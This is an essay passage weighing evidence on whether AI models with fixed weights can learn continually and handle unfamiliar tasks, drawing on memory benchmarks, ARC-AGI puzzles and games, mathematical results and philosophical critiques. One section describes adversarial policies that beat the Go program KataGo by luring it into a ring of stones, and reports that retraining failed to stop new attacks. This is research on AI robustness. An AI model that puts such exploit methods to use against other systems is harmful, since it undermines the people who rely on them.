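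A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as for a network too simple to learn any intermediate features. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, so that the network always has some fresh units to learn with.

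Sutton now calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, in Sequoia Capital's interview with him and Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they tested whether networks could still learn new tasks, not whether they remembered the old ones.

### The tests of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, tools such as Codex and Claude Cowork let agents keep memories and skills between tasks without changing the model's weights. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks built to measure how much this helps, on subjects from software repair to forecasting world events, and adds its own on machine-learning research.

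A high score on such a benchmark may only mean that the model was good to begin with. To separate learning from prior ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once without. They define its gain as

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure column names and lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer, and it scores higher if it runs fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

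Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the prompt. The table shows how different kinds of memory affected GPT-5.4.

| Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18 |
| Codex, which summarises when the history gets long | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $63 |
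| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. It did beat most of those systems, but not Mem0, and its score has a margin of error of nine points. The systems tested often stuck to an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong, and some kept out-of-date beliefs after conditions changed. So they can learn in use, but they are bad at unlearning, which they also need to do in a changing world. The researchers tested only context-based systems, not any that update weights.

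*Continual Learning Exam* used newer models and longer work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments from the same job, and an agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. One task is about maintaining the design of a computer chip, and its later assignments reuse a list of faults that the agent wrote earlier. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42% of the assignments with one attempt at each, and 48% when it received feedback after a failure and could try again. It completed all five assignments in 23% of the tasks.

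These results are weaker evidence about learning than the name suggests. The later tasks are also harder, so an agent that remembered everything could still fail them because it lacked the ability. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of memory would require running the systems with their memories wiped before each task, which they didn't do.

### The doubts of 2025, a year later

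In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". He thought that without progress on it, AI would automate less than a quarter of white-collar employment, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how RL works. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and needed more experience for each improvement, but that these differences were of degree and already shrinking.

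Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel later that year, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei said the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The 2026 benchmark results don't seem to show one. But memory did improve performance, so the results also don't support Patel's 2025 complaint that users are stuck with whatever abilities a model has "out of the box".

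Patel once argued that training models in skills beforehand made little sense if they would soon learn on the job. In *The next big breakthrough*, he now sees such training as a way to make an agent competent enough to start working and learn the rest on the job. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, after which a thumbs-up would prompt the base model to absorb what the AI had learned. He takes seriously the view that a long enough prompt could hold six months of experience on the job, but still thinks that lasting skills have to go into the weights.

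Sutton hasn't changed his view. When the interviewer suggested that today's assistants learn through memories and in-context learning, he answered, "Their weights never change." This is true, but like Bouchard's remark about frozen weights, it assumes that learning requires changing weights, which is the point in dispute. The big world hypothesis gives him a better argument, because it implies that an agent has to keep adjusting. An agent can make some of those adjustments through notes and prompts, but Sutton and Javed are betting that it can't make enough of them that way. Their new company, Oak Lab, is trying to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

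### Learning outside the training tasks

Even if in-context learning is real learning, sceptics can say that it is one more fixed skill. The learning procedure came from training, so it may work only on tasks like those in training. In the mip example, the rule "multiply the number by itself, but answer 0 if it is above 4" fits all three examples. A learner that gives this rule zero prior probability will never arrive at it, however much evidence it sees, because updating on evidence only multiplies that zero.

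A learner can cope with tasks that were extremely rare in its training if it gets a few more examples, as long as its prior is broad enough to include them. Suppose the prior gives a rule one chance in a million, and each new example is twice as likely under that rule as under the alternatives. Then 20 examples bring the rule to about even odds, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The need for a broad prior is a reason to train on as many kinds of task as possible, even ones with no practical use.

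AdA agents trained on 200 million tasks did worse on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 25 billion, so variety in training did improve the ability to learn. AdA also kept improving for up to 13 trials, although it had trained with at most six. But it failed a hand-made task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which human players managed. This situation hardly ever came up in its training. Even the hand-made tasks took place in the same simulated world as the training tasks, with the same sorts of objects and rules.

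The language models that Asawa and colleagues tested were just as uneven. They had learned something useful about forecasting sales by the third problem, but they learned almost nothing in a task about comparing medical studies, even though experts had confirmed that there was a pattern. Misleading correlations within each study seem to have kept the models from finding it.

A learner of this kind may also fail to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that standard meta-learning produces agents that act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds, which is how Friedman thought people could treat every situation. To address this, they train an agent with several predictors that tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones. The agent learns from experience what to do when the predictors disagree, for example to prefer an option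 with known payoffs. This worked in simple choice experiments, but the agent still needs prior practice with disagreement, and it can recognise that a situation is unfamiliar without knowing the right response.

Animals such as Dunlap's flies also learn with procedures fitted by evolution, and people learn to drive with brains that evolved long before roads. A learning procedure can therefore work on tasks very different from those that shaped it. Outsiders can't easily tell how different those tasks can be for a commercial language model, because companies seldom disclose its training data, and a task that looks new may have appeared there thousands of times.

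## How do current systems perform on changed and unfamiliar tasks?

Because training data is mostly secret, researchers who want to test how a model handles new tasks have to supply those tasks themselves. Some change a task the model already does well. Others invent tasks it is unlikely to have been trained on, or give it problems that nobody has solved.

### A weak player that beats the best Go programs

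The best programs for the board game Go have been stronger than any person for about a decade. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat one of these programs, KataGo. The opponent learned by playing KataGo repeatedly while KataGo's weights stayed fixed. It came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent.

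A program trained to beat the Go system KataGo lured it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used the same trick without computer help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training would solve the problem. KataGo's developers had already added positions with such rings to its training. The researchers also trained a program over nine rounds, finding a new attack each time and training the program against it, and they built another player on a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The attackers won about nine games in ten against the developers' improved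 version and about eight in ten against each of the others, mostly with new variations on the ring.

KataGo and its attackers both played by the ordinary rules of Go, so a fixed skill can have a weakness even when the task hasn't changed. Adding examples of the known failures didn't remove the weakness. However, the attackers had practised at length against a player that couldn't respond by learning, and they were looking for its weakest point. Their success is little evidence of how often KataGo would fail against someone simply trying to play well.

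### Detours in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, designed much like a language model, on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides, without giving it a map. The network gave valid directions nearly every time it was asked for a route between two points it had not connected before.

The researchers then closed 1% of the streets to force the network to take detours. By Vafa's account, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. When the team reconstructed the map implied by the network's directions, they found streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others or in impossible directions. The network had learned which turns usually follow which, and that was enough until a detour took it off the usual routes. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent can't do well under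 enough shifts without an accurate causal model.

But a network trained on random wandering through the streets handled detours much better than one trained on sensible routes. Its training data presumably included what happens after turns that no sensible driver would make. Both networks had fixed weights, so the second network's failure came at least partly from a lack of variety in its training data.

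### Familiar problems with one thing changed

The Go and taxi systems each learned a single task. Researchers test language models in a similar way by rewriting well-known exam questions. In an invented example, the original question asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive. A standard method gives 6, at x = 3. If the rewritten question requires x to be at least 4, the method still gives 6, but the right answer is 4 + 9/4, or 6.25.

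In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 problems from the hardest level of a popular mathematics benchmark so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the edited problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. The models often used the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

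Changing a problem can lower a model's score even when the solution method stays the same. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) altered the variables and constants in problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 41.9% to about 22%, so the model probably earned some of its original score by recalling published solutions.

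In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". The score of Llama 3.3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning first, fell by 38 points. The scores of the two models trained to reason before answering fell much less, by 16 points for o3-mini and 9 for DeepSeek-R1. The change probably makes the questions harder for doctors too, because they have to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one.

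This is some evidence that reasoning narrows the gap, but all these models are now far behind the best, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remains. Once researchers publish their altered questions, companies can train on them. If a newer model does equally well on the original and altered questions, it may have learned to check its methods or it may have trained on both sets, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the training data. Tests that change conditions during a task, such as Asawa and colleagues' database task, avoid some of this problem, and some 2026 systems still failed to adjust to the changes.

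### Puzzles that nobody should be able to practise

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, made the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test for it. In one of them, now part of ARC-AGI-1, each example shows a grid with some green lines and an answer in which every area enclosed by the lines is yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle.

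Language models did badly on these puzzles at first. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. That December, a preview of o3 solved 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize (2025) calls o3's result the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% for about 50 cents a puzzle.

By then the foundation had released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles may combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the puzzle itself. In one, small coloured shapes at the edge of the grid serve as a key. Each has a different number of holes, and the solver must give every other shape the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the set, explains that every task is unique so that nobody can prepare for it. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved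 it.

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, Claude 3.7 scored 0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, as eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reported. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had recorded 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system by the start-up Poetiq. The winner of the 2025 competition, whose entrants have very limited computing power, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle.

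A year later, the ARC Prize winner scored 91.25%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winners' own press release, credits Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit group in Vienna. Their system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Four of the 3,543 teams passed 85%, the score required for a grand prize that nobody had won before.

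### Learning a game without instructions

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 comes with examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player steers a block through a maze. Certain tiles turn or recolour a pattern in the corner of the screen, which the player has to match to the pattern on a door before running out of moves.

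The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, trying everything until something works earns a very low score. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

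This scale is demanding. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, roughly the score for finishing every level with 44% more actions than the second-best player. But the scale's strictness doesn't explain how badly models did at launch. The foundation planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%. The best score in March was 0.37%, so the models must have failed to finish most levels.

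ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The models often learned correctly what an action did to nearby squares but formed a false idea of how the whole game worked. They sometimes gave up correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

Scores then rose very fast. The table gives results on hidden games under the official conditions.

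| Model | Score reported | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9% on the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote each game's rules as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves.

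Companies have since released newer models. The ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entrants again couldn't use the large commercial models, also ended in December. Chen's team came second of 4,923, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner and nearly 12 ahead of a team from Nvidia. The press release from Chen's team gives these margins but no scores. No successor to ARC-AGI-3 has appeared, but ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

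### Forgetting after every move

The dispute over Astra's two scores began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders say they were surprised that the model could hardly play the benchmark's little games, even though it had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. To match how it runs Sol in its own products, OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves and had it summarise the record when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose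 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had chosen a simple harness to make models easy to compare and their weaknesses easy to see. Chollet replied that running each company's model with different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. For Astra, ARC Prize published results from both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records, as in OpenAI's experiment.

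| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Higher reasoning effort made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished games in fewer actions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there was little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the game may have mattered more for Astra than OpenAI's account of Sol suggests.

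TNW is right that many reports, including its own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. They should have used Astra's 62.7%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The harness, called the Provider Adapter, contains no information about the games. It only lets the model remember what it has seen and thought, which a person would also need to do to play well.

A harness that does contain such information gives very different results. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had supplied the understanding, much as Evans supplied it to ANALOGY. Strands Agents claims that its general-purpose harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the claim holds up for games that neither the model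 nor the harness's makers had seen, another company's model had a similar ability that did not show under the official conditions.

Astra earned both scores with the same fixed weights, and the difference between the scores depended on what it could remember within a game. It started each game without the rules and came to play about as efficiently as a good human beginner. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that a model with fixed weights has only fixed skills. It also weakens Bouchard's complaint about slow learning, since Astra learned each game in about as few actions as a person.

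### Practice, price and small worlds

A sceptic can reply that Astra had practised on similar games. The hidden games were new to it, but OpenAI knew what kind of games they were. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, and a company that pays for hundreds of copied websites could easily have a model write thousands of grid games. On this view, the training gave Astra one more fixed skill, exploring small grid games.

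Practice can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI tripled Sol's score without retraining it, and even a well-practised player has to work out the rules of each new game. But the rise from 0.37% to 99.9% in under six months could have come either from models becoming much better learners in general or from companies training them on such games. Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. That would follow only if companies hadn't prepared for the test, which nobody outside them can check.

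The hidden games prevent a simpler kind of preparation, in which a model learns from a manual for each game. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 got a perfect score on the public games and wrote manuals for them. After learning from those manuals, a much smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.4%. Playing a game well takes little intelligence once someone has explained it, so high scores on public games are poor evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

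The competition results for ARC-AGI-2 also suggest that practice matters. People who knew the puzzle format built the winning systems for it, and the systems ran on modest hardware. If such a system can solve 91% of a set when the best commercial models could solve almost none of it in early 2025, then a high score doesn't require general intelligence. The system still needs some ability to infer a rule from a few examples, because the hidden puzzles are all different.

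The second objection is cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, so the hidden set had at most 110 games, and each cost at least $170 on average. People in the foundation's tests tried about one game every ten minutes, which would cost $5 a game at $30 an hour. Astra learned from as little experience as a person, but at more than 30 times the price. That would matter to an employer today, but it matters less to the argument about fixed skills, because a skill can be new even if it is expensive to acquire, and prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly.

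The most serious objection is that grid games are a small world. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The games also have no opponents that adapt. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is one. Its president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra "a meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, partly because of how efficiently it learns to solve unfamiliar games.

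Commercial video games are a little closer to the real world. OpenAI cites a run in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game has chance events and many interacting rules, but it is a sequel, and people had written a lot about the original.

### One correct new idea

In the November 2025 post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard wrote that there was "not one example" of a language model producing a correct new idea, and took this as evidence that the models generalise poorly. Bouchard added that even a million times more data and computing power might not be enough to produce one.

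The claim was doubtful even then. In 2023 FunSearch, a DeepMind system, had a language model write programs while a separate program scored the results and kept the best. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before that had 496. In 2025 a similar system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. Anyone can check both results. The language model had to write the programs that worked, even if Bouchard could reply that the credit belongs to the search, which threw away an enormous number of useless ones.

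The results from 2026 are much harder to explain away. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. According to the conjecture, if no single line is the only connection between two parts of a network, one can always choose a collection of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry.

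These results aren't all equally certain. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, such a proof is almost certainly correct. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain mistakes, and these remain claims until mathematicians check them. But Bouchard's "not one example" would be false if even one of the checked results were new.

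Lean can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that the model had found solutions that were already published. Novelty was also in question in December 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that an OpenAI paper might contain a new mathematical theory rather than only a solution to an existing problem, but that a dispute over which earlier work it should have cited cast doubt on this.

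A correct proof of something nobody had proved can't have been in the training data, so secrecy is less of a problem here than with exams. It is still hard to tell how far the proof goes beyond that data. It may combine known methods in an unusual order, which would be impressive but still compositional generalisation, or it may depend on a new method. Outsiders also don't know how many problems the model attempted. The 722 manuscripts would represent a high success rate if it tried 1,000 problems, but a tiny one if it tried a million.

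Mathematics also suits trained systems unusually well. A program can check the answers, so a model can practise as much as its developers can pay for. Mathematical facts don't change, so nothing a model learned in training will go out of date. The new results are strong evidence against Bouchard's view that models can master little beyond the data they received, but they aren't evidence about how models perform when conditions change.

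### Two rejected papers

Bouchard also argued that a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data could never do research as people do, because a researcher's work changes constantly. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave research questions from two unpublished projects, meant for the leading AI conference NeurIPS, to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original projects judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

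The projects were unpublished, so the agents are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. This is less of a concern here than in most tests, but the test is very small. A researcher whose work was good enough half the time would still have two papers in a row rejected one time in four. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but their own ideas about how to answer them may have made them harder to satisfy. The agents were also weaker than models released later that year.

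A mathematician who gives a model an open conjecture has already decided what would count as success, and a checker can confirm it. In the research projects, by contrast, the agents had to decide which experiments were worth running and whether the results supported an interesting conclusion. Their success at the engineering fits the large amount of programming practice that companies buy for their models. If the agents lacked the judgement to make these decisions, it will be harder to train, because nobody can write a program that reliably recognises a good research paper.

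## Does a future of a wholly new kind defeat every trained system?

The grid games and open conjectures were new to the models, but the rules of each game and the facts of mathematics stayed the same. A sceptic can accept that trained systems combine skills and learn while in use, and still hold that training could not prepare them for some futures. A system's way of learning also comes from its training, so a strange enough future would defeat that too.

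Every trained system almost certainly has some future it can't handle. This doesn't matter much, because general intelligence requires competence in only a good share of new conditions. A stronger claim is that such futures are common or important enough to keep any trained system from being generally intelligent.

### What reinforcement learning takes for granted

Lehman and colleagues criticise the Markov decision process, the mathematical description of a task behind most reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and fixed probabilities then determine the next state. Training looks for the way of acting with the highest average value of

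G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The first problem is the assumption that the probabilities are the same in training and in use. Researchers have relaxed this in many ways, for example by letting the probabilities vary within limits, but whoever designs the training still has to choose the limits. The designer therefore has to anticipate the future, and the agent never practises doing so.

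Second, γ makes the agent give almost no weight to the distant future. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves about 0.004% of its value. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is 100 seconds, and a loss of a million points that far ahead counts the same as a loss of about 43 points now. Raising γ gives later rewards more weight but tends to slow learning.

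Third, training usually consists of episodes that each start afresh. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly sooner receives no penalty, because the next episode begins with new motors.

Finally, the agent maximises an average, which ignores how much results vary. If two taxi firms both average 40 minutes, but one varies by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20, someone with a train to catch would care which one came. This is the easiest problem to fix, since designers can penalise missed trains or use methods that account for variation. But Lehman and colleagues point out that those methods measure risk only across the situations in training.

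They also argue that harder training on such a description may make a system more fragile. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly on a normal day. If airports never close in training, an agent that learns to plan flights will cut the reserve fuel to nothing, and the better it learns, the less fuel the aircraft will have left when an airport does close.

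The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence described earlier is mixed on how often it operates. Practising a standard method made one small model worse at some matrix problems, but training on random routes made the Manhattan network better at detours. Training can make a system more fragile when it covers a narrow range of situations and less fragile when it covers a wide one.

The criticism also concerns what training rewards, but a network may learn more than training rewards. Lehman and colleagues expect an agent trained by meta-learning to identify which familiar task it faces and then apply a stored solution, because the formula requires nothing more. They cited language models' early failures on the ARC puzzles as a sign of what was missing, but GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games have since weakened that evidence.

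### Mussels in the Great Lakes

Lehman and colleagues call the usual method "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add others they can imagine, train one system on all of them and release it. Evolution instead diversifies and filters. It keeps producing different organisms, unplanned events remove some of them, and the survivors vary again. This process has no fixed time horizon, and everything can change, including how animals learn. Organisms also surprise one another, as when a new predator appears.

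Their main example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s in ships' ballast tanks. It outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes, although its ancestors had never lived in America. They contrast the mussel with a self-driving system trained only in the United States, which they doubt would work in Britain.

The mussel is an odd example to use against fixed skills, however, because it learns very little and succeeded mostly with inherited skills that happened to suit the new lakes. It is also a survivor, and people pay less attention to the many species that reach a new continent and die out. Even trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million years, became extinct. Life as a whole has proved robust, but most of the species that ever existed have died out.

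The paper's proposals range from modest to speculative. Language models could invent unusual but realistic situations for training, though this still depends on anticipating them. Developers could train many different solutions to ordinary tasks and discard those that fail on rare cases. They could also build simulated worlds in which agents keep setting each other new problems, but nobody yet knows how to keep the problems new for long.

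Perhaps the most practical idea is to train competing models on text in the order people wrote it, and keep the ones that cope best with what came next. A model that had read nothing after 1990 would have to deal with the web and then smartphones, which were real surprises rather than ones invented for a test. Models selected this way might still be good only at the kinds of surprise that have already happened. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to the unforeseen may be impossible to define mathematically.

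### When the rook moves like a bishop

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes testing for this kind of robustness with games whose rules change without warning. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. In these games, the rewards, available actions, observations and responses to actions can all change abruptly at any point. The player doesn't know which games are possible, let alone which one it is playing.

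They would test agents on tasks close to their training and tasks far from it. A program trained on ordinary chess would first play close variants of the game, with a shuffled starting position or new pieces. Then it would play poker or backgammon after seeing only 5 to 10 demonstration games. It would get no model of the rules, so it couldn't search ahead as chess programs do.

Samothrakis and colleagues report no results from such games, but they illustrate the problem with a small experiment. They trained a neural network on points that followed a simple pattern, with a gap in the middle. Its error on new points was about 0.01 outside the gap and 0.29 inside it. They think a person would easily continue the pattern across the gap. They say a method that searches for formulas would also succeed, but it becomes impossibly slow as the number of inputs grows.

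The test would fill a gap, because ARC-AGI-3 never changes a game's rules partway through. But as with the seasons described earlier, the result would depend on how long each change lasted. If the rook changed its move once and then kept the new one, a person would probably notice within a few moves and adjust. A system that did this about as well as people do would pass any reasonable version of the test.

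Also, a designer has to write the changes and so would foresee them, even if the player wouldn't. Companies could train models for such changes, as they could for ARC-AGI-3.

### Uses that nobody can list

Some critics claim that no algorithm could be generally intelligent. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start from the uses of ordinary objects. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can power a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts. Nobody could write a complete list of such uses, and nobody can deduce one from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't infer from this that it has sharp corners that could crack a coconut.

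They then argue that an algorithm can work only with the categories and properties its makers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine them in new ways, but it can't discover a use that depends on something outside them. General intelligence requires finding such uses, so no algorithm can have it.

The first step is right, but the second is wrong because a system can have a vocabulary for describing uses without having a list of them. Nobody could list every book that people will write in English, yet 26 letters and some punctuation are enough to write any of them. Similarly, a robot with a camera and an arm doesn't need "coconut cracker" on a list of uses for an engine block. It can already bring a coconut down on the corner of the block, and its camera can show that the shell has split.

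Roli and colleagues accept that such a robot might hit on the right movement by chance, but they say it couldn't tell which chance discoveries were useful, and that finding a solution with several steps would depend on blind luck over an unknown length of time. This argument is about how long the search takes, so it no longer shows that the search is impossible. As noted earlier, search time depends on how good a system's guesses are, and a model trained on human writing doesn't guess blindly.

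Roli and colleagues also concede that people can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it left out, though they can never finish extending it. They compare this to Gödel's proof that ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians still use arithmetic, and Roli and colleagues say that it very rarely fails in practice. So the argument rules out a finished list of everything that could matter, but not a system that keeps adding to its list.

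The other half of their case concerns goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things make and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals, which algorithms can't. This may be true, but a machine that became competent at whatever people asked of it would be generally intelligent in the sense at issue, even if it didn't set its own goals. Roli and colleagues also say that nothing an AI does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model's weights and context are such a history.

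Jaeger still defends the distinction. The notes to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) stress the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This is a better place to look for a weakness in trained systems, since the agents whose research papers were rejected may have lacked that ability. But this is evidence only about those agents, and better ones may not have the same weakness.

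*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not "in the world" because they have no body, childhood or culture. Fjelland adds that they can't understand causes because they can't intervene. Some agents can now intervene by running experiments on software or testing what a game's controls do, though they may still be unable to do so in places like kitchens and hospitals.

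### Models that are never exact

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) that the world is too complex for machine intelligence. Traffic, weather and conversation are complex systems, in which new kinds of element keep appearing, behaviour depends on context, and the frequencies of events don't stabilise however long we observe them. A mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables, and a statistical one also needs representative samples. Complex systems provide neither, so the models will diverge from reality. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that engineers, who can design an AI only with such models, can't build one with even an insect's ability to get about in the world.

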